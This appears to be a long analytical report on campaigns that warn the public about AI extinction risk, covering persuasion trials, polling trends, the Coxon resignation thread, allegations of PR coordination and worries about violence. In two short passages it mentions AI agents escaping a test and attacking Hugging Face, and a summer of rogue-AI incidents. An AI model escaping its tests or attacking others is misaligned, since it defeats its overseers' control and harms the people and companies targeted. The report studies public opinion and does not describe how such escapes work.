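The largest trials tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some from Britain, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that tone and political slant would not differ between groups.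 Each participant saw five headlines on one topic (extinction, present harms or benefits), except for a control group, which saw none.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up a point while everyone else stays the same. On a ten-point scale, the rise in the third experiment was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

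The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect, three or four would still appear true on average.

The experiments showed no consistent sign that extinction headlines distracted people from present harms. In the first, the headlines slightly increased people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harm as well. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third and largest, the difference was tiny and in the other direction. People rated present harms as more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had seen. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*,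 Gilardi said that the public debate should not be "either-or".

This result only partly answers the objection that AI-risk campaigns distract from other problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals but notes that it leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A person can worry about two things at once, but a foundation that spends another million dollars on extinction risk has a million less for work on biased algorithms, whatever the public thinks.

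People may agree that AI could end humanity and still expect that it won't, which also limits what campaigners can conclude from the trials. Hoes and Gilardi's most consistent result concerns beliefs about what AI is capable of. After the first experiment, they realised that their question had combined how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter.

### The messages people prefer

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. People aged 18 to 24 were a partial exception, placing existential risk fourth out of six. The overall result agrees with the Seismic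 Foundation's finding that the public ranks extinction lowest among worries about AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. On this account, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention but then leads most people to dismiss the message.

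The test can't show whether that happens. A forced choice always ranks one message last, but that message may still persuade people. When pollsters ask about each worry separately, concern about losing control of AI (around 60%) is as common as concern about jobs (57%). People also may not be good at predicting what would persuade them. Johanna's frightening article, which the theory suggests should have met the most resistance, raised risk perceptions and support for a pause more than her hopeful one. Its lower credibility does fit the theory, though, and it would still be sensible for a campaign that needs mass support to open with a subject people already care about.

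The third explanation is also dated. By August 2026 there was a real case of AI agents escaping a test and attacking a company, Hugging Face, which there had not been when the paper came out. That summer the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and that liberals found it fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script described the attack on Hugging Face instead. Many participants were horrified and no longer found catastrophe implausible.

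Engagious calls the effect sizeable, but it had no control group and changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it removed a claim that AI makes people dumber and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The result is a good reason to run a randomised trial of the two scripts.

Participants in the July groups supported six proposed policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" and reports of worrying incidents, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a campaign for those policies may not need to convince people that extinction is likely.

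### Changing minds and getting signatures

Few AI-risk studies measure what people do. Johanna found that readers of the hopeful and frightening articles were somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information or talk about the risks in the next six months. People often fail to carry out such intentions.

The best evidence on this point comes from research on other causes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI chatbots try to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic, a comparison missing for the Fund's chatbot. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the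 share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The researchers found no clear relationship between how much an approach changed opinions and how many signatures it won. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of chatbot and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither could be distinguished from chance. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

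Opinions also changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from those who already did. An explanatory video that wins over sceptics may therefore bring in few letters to Congress, while one that tells sympathisers exactly what to do may bring in many without persuading anyone. This gives some support to Trazzi's explanation of why Siliconversations' small audience sent so many emails.

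Campaigners should be careful about applying these numbers to their own work. A video cannot answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can, and 15 or eight approaches is a small sample for estimating a correlation. Signing a petition is also much easier than joining a protest or changing careers.

### Paid attention and fading effects

Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants, who spent an average of seven minutes in conversation. They warn that this much attention may be hard to get outside a paid survey, and suggest that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle. The same problem affects every trial on Prolific. A participant who has agreed to read an article will usually read it, but someone on YouTube can ignore a video's title or leave after ten seconds. A trial therefore estimates a message's effect on people who receive it. To estimate the average effect across its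 whole audience, a campaign has to multiply that figure by the share who receive the message.

People who choose to watch a video may also differ from people whom a researcher pays to watch it. They may be more attentive, which would make the message more effective, or already convinced, which would leave fewer opinions to change. Ideally, a trial of a YouTube video would measure its effect on people who would have clicked on it without being paid.

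Changes in opinion can also fade. Georgiadis did not measure how long her effects lasted, but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Half is a reasonable placeholder for planning, though it could be too high for a 30-second clip and too low for a book. News about AI may revive an opinion that had begun to fade.

The following illustration combines these pieces, starting from the view count that The Philadelphia Inquirer reported for ControlAI's paid collaboration. Of the other three inputs, two are assumptions and one comes from Johanna's experiment.

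| Step | Figure used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Views | reported | 1,600,000 |
| Different US adults who reach the argument | 40% of views, assumed | 640,000 |
| People who change their answer to "extremely high" risk | 7 in 100, measured for an article | 44,800 |
| Changes that last | half, assumed | 22,400 |

About 0.008% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would be 22,400 people. Johanna's groups had about 300 people each, so given sampling error, the true effect could be between about 3 and 11 in 100. That would give a total of roughly 10,000 to 35,000 people, before allowing for errors in the assumptions.

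Whether this is a good result depends on the aim. If a few hundred of those people went to work on AI safety, it would be a great success for recruitment, but no national poll could detect the change. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or about eight million US adults. A campaign could run hundreds of videos as successful as this one before their combined effect showed up, so a video may have worked even if polls stay flat, and a rise in the polls is almost no evidence that it did.

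### What the polls show

In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought the government should give priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

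The eight-in-ten figure is a weaker measure of salience than it appears, because people rated each goal separately and could call all of them important. Most also rated the environment and the economy as important. In Jain's poll, voters had to choose, and 6% chose AI.

Opinion on the pace of AI was already much the same before the summer's incidents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February. The Pew and AP-NORC polls are not strictly comparable, because Pew let people say they were not sure and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, Pew's figure was 75%, well above AP-NORC's. Small changes in wording can also move such results by several points. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans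 and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly, so the total must have been below 71%. Less than three weeks earlier, a similar YouGov question had produced a total of 71%. A difference between one pollster's figure from before September and another's from after it is therefore not enough to show a trend.

Repeated questions from the same pollster are more informative. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. Quinnipiac University asked about jobs and daily life in April 2025 and again for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the changes.

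| Answer | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | +2 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | +11 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 | +14 |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 24%, December 2025 | 34%, summer 2026 | +10 |

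Pew's two-point change is barely larger than its 2026 survey's margin of error of 1.8 points. The Existential Risk Observatory's ten-point increase is probably real among the people it samples, but with about 300 respondents, the true increase could be as small as three points. Those respondents are Prolific users, who volunteer for online surveys and may follow news about computers more closely than other Americans. The Observatory does not consider the 34% figure very meaningful on its own and puts more trust in the direction of the change.

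Support for slowing AI down also doesn't imply support for stopping it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but they also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%. MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI want something closer to a ban.

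### How much credit campaigns can claim

Americans became more worried about AI on several measures during 2025 and 2026, just as campaigners turned to mass audiences. The size and timing of the changes suggest that campaign videos can explain only a small part of the increase.

The Observatory's increase from 24% to 34% would represent 27 million people if it held for all US adults. In the illustration, 3.5 of every 100 adults who reached the argument changed their answer permanently. At that rate, campaigners would have needed to reach about 770 million US adults to produce the increase, nearly three times the US adult population. Georgiadis's 40% is higher and closer to what the Observatory measures. If half of those changes lasted, campaigners would still have had to reach 135 million adults in about eight months. The most popular campaign videos have each had around ten million views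 worldwide.

This arithmetic leaves out indirect effects. A viewer may tell friends, and a journalist may see a video and write about it. A campaign may also persuade a senator who then speaks to millions on television. These effects could be larger than the direct ones, but nobody seems to have measured them.

The timing of the increases in awareness is also little evidence that campaigns work. In the Observatory's series, awareness rose from 7% to 12% in the four months after ChatGPT came out, then by three points in the following year, nine over the next 20 months, and ten in the first part of 2026. Campaigners were active in the first and last of these periods, when awareness rose fastest, and *TIME* published Yudkowsky's article in the first. But AI companies were active in both periods too, and their products gave people something to worry about. The Observatory, which exists to raise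 awareness, attributes the latest rise mainly to faster progress in AI and to a summer of incidents with rogue AI that the media covered heavily.

Search data show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction that leading scientists signed. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The data suggest that a news story about one family attracted more interest in regulation than several years of warnings from experts. They do not show that the letter and statement had no effect, because people can hear of a danger without searching for it.

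Worry about jobs is another rival explanation. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce employment rose by 14 points in less than a year, more than any other measure in the table. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was self-driving trucks taking his job. Someone with that worry could think AI is developing too fast without seeing a video about superintelligence. By September the heads of leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, and their statements probably reached more people than any campaign group could.

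An analysis of 25,000 online videos reportedly found that pro-AI content had three times the reach of critical content, yet Quinnipiac polling found that Americans had become less favourable to AI. If the reach figure is right, either the favourable videos persuaded few people, or events and experience outweighed them. Both possibilities should make campaigners cautious about their own view counts.

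Campaigns may still have helped people make sense of events. Most participants in Engagious's August groups had never heard of the attack on Hugging Face, although it had been in the news, and it alarmed them only once somebody explained it. An incident can provide evidence that campaigners cannot produce themselves, but many people will miss it or not see why it matters unless someone tells them.

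## Backlash and the charge of manufactured alarm

A campaign can alienate people it might have persuaded. Supporters of the cause were already arguing about this in 2010, when a graduate student in mathematics posted *Existential Risk and Public Relations* on LessWrong. The student wanted more people to take existential risk seriously and thought the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was putting them off.

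### The credibility argument

The student's argument has four steps:

1. People who hear a claim they find incredible think less of the speaker.
2. They also think less of whatever the speaker supports. The student borrowed a comparison from the blogger Yvain, who likened the brain to LessWrong's voting system. Someone with a cat allergy mentally gives "cats" a few downvotes, and a listener who votes down a speaker may vote down the speaker's cause as well.
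3. The reaction is stronger if listeners suspect that the speaker wants attention or status.
4. People who have never heard the speaker stay away too, because they don't want others to associate them with a cause that has a bad name.

None of this depends on whether the speaker is right. The student's example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, one named colleague would take responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety, and another would have the job of recognising the next Yudkowsky. Even if that was true, listeners could not check it, and it sounded like a bid for status.

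The student concluded that donations to the Institute probably did more harm than good. Donors who agreed, the student said, should tell the Institute that they would give only once it required its staff to be more careful. The student attributed the problem to social naivety and did not accuse Yudkowsky of bad faith.

Two people connected with the Institute had already replied, by the student's account. Carl Shulman accepted that it had done some damage but thought its overall effect was good. Michael Vassar, as the student understood him, thought anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth having. The student was unsure of this reading and asked Vassar to clarify his view in public. A recruiter looking for a few researchers might be able to accept losing such people, but a campaign that needs voters can't.

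The first commenter thought the post was an understatement. A recent quarrel had driven a popular contributor off LessWrong, and the commenter wrote that an outsider who read about it would reasonably suspect a cult. Other readers went through published checklists of cult features and argued about how many applied to LessWrong. One took it as a good sign that so many critics had spoken up. But the discussion had moved from the warning about AI to the people giving it, which is the kind of damage the student had in mind.

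In 2014 the student added a note to the post. The student wrote that the concerns had been legitimate but less important than they had seemed, because they rested on an unrepresentative picture of the Institute, and that they no longer applied to MIRI.

The argument's main weakness is its evidence, which came from the student's own acquaintances. It also leaves out how many people a speaker wins over. A talk that wins over 20 people and puts off 100 still helps the cause if each person won over is worth more to it than five people put off, so Shulman could have been right.

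The harm a bad speaker does also depends on what the 100 would otherwise have heard. In 2010 most people would have heard nothing about AI risk from anyone else, so a bad speaker rarely turned them away from a better one. By 2026 Nobel Prize winners and the heads of AI companies were giving similar warnings, and a bad speaker could put off people whom a better one would soon have reached.

Researchers could test the argument by showing people the same warning under different names, then showing all of them a second warning from someone new. If people who distrusted the first speaker were also less willing to listen to the second, the bad impression would have spread to the cause. By itself, a low rating for the first speaker would show only that people disliked that person.

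The closest existing evidence weakly contradicts the student's worry. In the Existential Risk Observatory's small tests of news items, Yudkowsky's *TIME* article raised participants' estimates of extinction risk more than interviews on CNN and CNBC did. But each participant saw only one message, and they were members of the public, whereas the student was worried about academics.

### The Coxon thread

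The largest test of public reaction so far began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, 27, announced in a thread on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives".

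In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) took care to note that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

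According to *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (Merchant, 2026), Coxon also wrote that almost everyone at the two companies believed there was a decent chance their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a former colleague who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied within a day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

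Hubinger agreed with Coxon less closely than the word "correct" suggests, because Coxon was writing about the end of the decade, little more than three years away, and Hubinger about the next ten years. Other researchers joined in, and Merchant linked to posts by several who still worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. Because these researchers chose to post, their views can't show what almost everyone at the companies believed, though a staff survey could.

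The thread had 123 million views within about a day, nearly three-quarters of the 169 million reported by 13 September. Interviews on television and elsewhere followed. By 16 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slowing the development of powerful AI, according to an editor's note on *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026). Coxon may have influenced the timing, but Amodei had other reasons to speak that month, since the attack on Hugging Face had come to light only weeks earlier.

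People quickly fitted the thread into political quarrels they were already having. In *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, published on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Stauffer (2026) pointed out that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulation, and tagged the article "corruption" and "democrats". Stoller, who writes against corporate monopolies, feared that the AI companies would write the regulations themselves. Polls show no clear jump in the share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast.

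Critics also attacked Coxon's standing. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, wrote that Coxon had been at Anthropic "for all of four months". Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, put it at about six weeks, or a few months at most. Both figures are consistent with three years in the industry if he spent most of them at OpenAI. Critics who mentioned only his time at Anthropic made him look like a beginner. Headlines that called him an Anthropic researcher erred the other way by giving him the authority of a company he had only recently joined.

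The view count can also mislead, because X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and one person can account for several. If the average view lasted three seconds, 169 million views would amount to about 141,000 hours of attention. People spent 1.4 million hours, about ten times that estimate, watching 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027* video, which had fewer than nine million views. The thread probably had more effect through the news coverage it prompted. Merchant spent that week answering questions about extinction from people who don't usually talk much about AI.

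### Who arranged the publicity

A week after the thread, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called it the work of an organised group. He had argued with the Singularity Institute over its "Scary Idea" in 2010, and he had a stake in the matter because he works on building AGI. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he wrote that he had more or less believed the story until his son Zar looked into the details.

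According to Goertzel, the media presented Coxon as a programmer who took a fresh look at his work one day and was horrified. Goertzel thinks that Coxon had feared AGI long before he joined either company, and that he then chose his moment to go public, with support from a network of effective altruists who had a "well-honed media manipulation playbook".

ChinaTechNews's profile, *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), reports that he came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, while still at school, so that part of the charge is easy to accept. But many people in AI have read the book, and reading it as a teenager is no evidence of a plan. Will DePue, a former colleague, told The Wall Street Journal that Coxon was a "normal researcher", and the profile adds that he had never been the loudest critic of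 the technology.

Goertzel himself accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". In the version he retells, Coxon left the company two months before his equity vested, although an activist who was faking that fear would have had a good reason to wait.

On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any third-party organisation. A copy of its summary survives on the forum Free Republic, in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026). The claims rest on unnamed sources, and Pirate Wires was not neutral, since it called the firm's clients "safetyists" and blamed Coxon for stirring up panic.

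Even if the report is right about the bookings, that would not make Coxon insincere. Anyone whose post gets 123 million views in a day will receive more interview requests than one person can handle, and a publicist can sort through them. People who leave companies to speak out often have lawyers for the same reason. Goertzel's own concession is consistent with Coxon having both professional help and real belief.

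The denial is more of a problem. It was true at the time if Coxon took on the firm later, but false if DEY. was already working for him. He might also have accepted help that the firm gave on behalf of other clients and not thought of it as working with anyone. The summary doesn't date the denial or the first booking, so readers can't tell which happened.

One source made the more serious allegation that DEY. had booked Nate Soares of MIRI in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. If so, someone at the firm probably knew about the announcement beforehand. But Soares may have been giving interviews for other reasons, such as the first anniversary of his book with Yudkowsky, which fell on 16 September, eight days after the thread.

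Even advance planning would not mean that anyone had faked the thread's popularity. A publicist who books interviews after a post has spread adds nothing to the views it already has. Faking it would mean paying for views, running automated accounts, or asking a crowd to repost at an agreed time. The summary includes no such allegation. A few hundred friends could have given the thread a start, as early votes do on Reddit, but 500 accounts would each have had to bring in 246,000 views to reach the first day's total.

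X could use its own records to check whether the thread was boosted. It would look at which accounts reposted the thread in the first hour, when they were created, and whether they usually act together. Outsiders can run a rougher check on public posts, looking for identical wording and for accounts that post about nothing else.

The main lesson for campaigns comes from Coxon's denial that he was working with anyone. If he had told the first interviewer that a publicist was helping with requests, few people would have cared. The denial let Pirate Wires present an ordinary service as a secret. Campaigners who help someone in this position should agree beforehand on an accurate answer about who is helping, because a journalist will certainly ask.

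### Campaigns against the campaigners

Safety advocates also face organised opponents. Model Republic, a publication that investigates those opponents, is linked to the Midas Project, the watchdog group whose stories one of the Frame fellows was to publicise. Because the Midas Project is itself an advocacy group, Model Republic's findings call for as much caution as those of Pirate Wires.

In September 2026 Model Republic published an analysis of more than 10,000 posts attacking AI safety advocates. The number alone is weak evidence of coordination, because in a month when one thread about extinction passed 169 million views, thousands of people could have written hostile posts unprompted. Stronger evidence would be a pattern in the posts, such as the same phrases appearing within minutes on otherwise unrelated accounts. Showing that safety advocates had boosted Coxon would require the same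 kind of evidence.

In November Model Republic followed this with an investigation of more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to post. The payments are uncertain because creators often copy one another's arguments without being paid, so 80 similar videos could come from one paid script or from one popular video that the others imitated. Different groups may also have paid some of the 80.

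WIRED reported that Build American AI, an industry-funded advocacy group, offered creators $5,000 for a TikTok video. If 80 creators each accepted one such offer, the total would be $400,000, or four months of FLI's planned spending on its own creators. No evidence links the 80 influencers to that rate, but the sum gives an idea of how cheaply either side can fill a feed with its videos.

The table sets the allegations against both sides next to each other.

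| Allegation | Basis | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| DEY. booked Coxon's interviews | Unnamed sources | The firm's client list and the date it began work |
| DEY. booked Soares in advance | One unnamed source | Booking requests from before 8 September |
| More than 80 influencers took money | Model Republic's judgement that payment was likely | Contracts, invoices or admissions |
| Build American AI offered $5,000 a video | WIRED's reporting | Already specific; a list of those who accepted would show its scale |

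The AI industry and groups that warn about AI risk, including FLI and ControlAI, both pay creators, and this is not in itself a scandal. Secrecy is not confined to the industry, since Sabine Hossenfelder has described an anonymous offer to spread alarm. Both sides can be judged by how much of the script the payer controlled and whether viewers could find out who paid. American disclosure rules mostly do not cover this kind of advocacy, so viewers have to rely on creators and their sponsors to tell them.

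Campaigners would be wrong to dismiss all hostile comments as paid, even if some are. Merchant, Bode and Tenbarge each published criticism under their own names, and a campaign that calls such people shills will look unable to answer them.

### Does doom advertise the product?

Many of the critics think the alarm serves the AI companies. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story the industry itself has imposed. Tenbarge writes of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". The reasoning is that a machine that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, and buyers or investors may focus on that power and overlook the danger.

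The industry did not invent the story, though it may have used it. The Singularity Institute was warning about AI by 2010 and was not selling a chatbot, and Coxon came across the idea in a philosopher's book. Hubinger's reply would also be odd as advertising, because a customer who believed that a company might kill everyone and had no plan to prevent it might well ask the government to shut the company down.

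Industry-funded groups pay for videos that promote AI in other ways, which is further evidence against the charge. They would have little reason to do so if talk of extinction reliably helped sales. This isn't conclusive, because a company that sells itself as the careful choice may gain from fear that harms its rivals.

Merchant doesn't believe that AI will exterminate people either, but he thinks the technology companies are already doing enough harm that the idea of extinction may help strengthen the movement against them. He and Ball disagree about the alarm's main effect, which a trial could measure by showing people a warning like Coxon's, then asking whether they would pay for the company's product and whether they would support a law to restrain it.

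Stoller's objection is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on the companies lying. Executives can sincerely fear their own technology and still prefer rules they helped write. For Stoller, the immediate danger is that the people building AI will decide how they are governed, and Amodei's call for a slowdown fits that concern as well as honest fear. Judging such a call means checking who would enforce the proposed limits, whether they would bind the company that asked for them, and whether they would shut out smaller competitors.

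Bode similarly complains that the obsession with doomsday distracts attention from regulators that no longer function. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of such distraction in individual readers, but a newspaper that spends a week covering Coxon has less space that week for a failing regulator.

*Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) also accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was poised to kill everyone. That may be a fair criticism of some coverage, but Coxon's argument, as Stanciuc reports it, has nothing to do with awareness. A system could evade its makers' control without being conscious, just as a chess program can beat its makers without knowing that it is playing. If campaigners explained this in their first paragraph, careless reporters would be less likely to get it wrong and critics would have less to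 attack.

### Heated words and violence

If people believe a company is about to kill everyone, a few may see violence against it as self-defence. Critics have raised this worry since Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, in which he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His defenders reply that he was describing how states might enforce an international agreement, not telling readers to attack anyone. Yudkowsky has also argued that violence by individuals would be wrong and would not work.

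The distinction is sound, but a speaker can't be sure that every reader will notice it. Pointing out that almost everyone who worries about AI is peaceful doesn't help much either. If 50 million different people saw Coxon's thread, and one in ten million of them was capable of violence, that would be five people. Even a trial of 10,000 participants couldn't detect an effect on people that rare, so the studies of persuasion can neither confirm this danger nor rule it out.

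Staying quiet also has a downside. If the danger is real, people have a right to hear about it, and a rule against frightening the public would have silenced accurate warnings about other deadly products. Coxon's statement that the companies are "gambling with our lives" is harsh but a fair summary of what he believes, and Hubinger's reply from inside Anthropic was hardly milder. Their claims would be harder to check if they were vaguer.

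Campaigners can also criticise decisions without vilifying individual researchers, keep home addresses and families out of their material, and condemn threats at once, whoever makes them. They can also tell people what to do. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had left this out. A year earlier, a reader of *AI 2027* asked on Hacker News what to do and got little more than a suggestion to organise. Without a specific action, such as writing a letter or attending a meeting, people who have just learned that their family may die have to work out a response alone.
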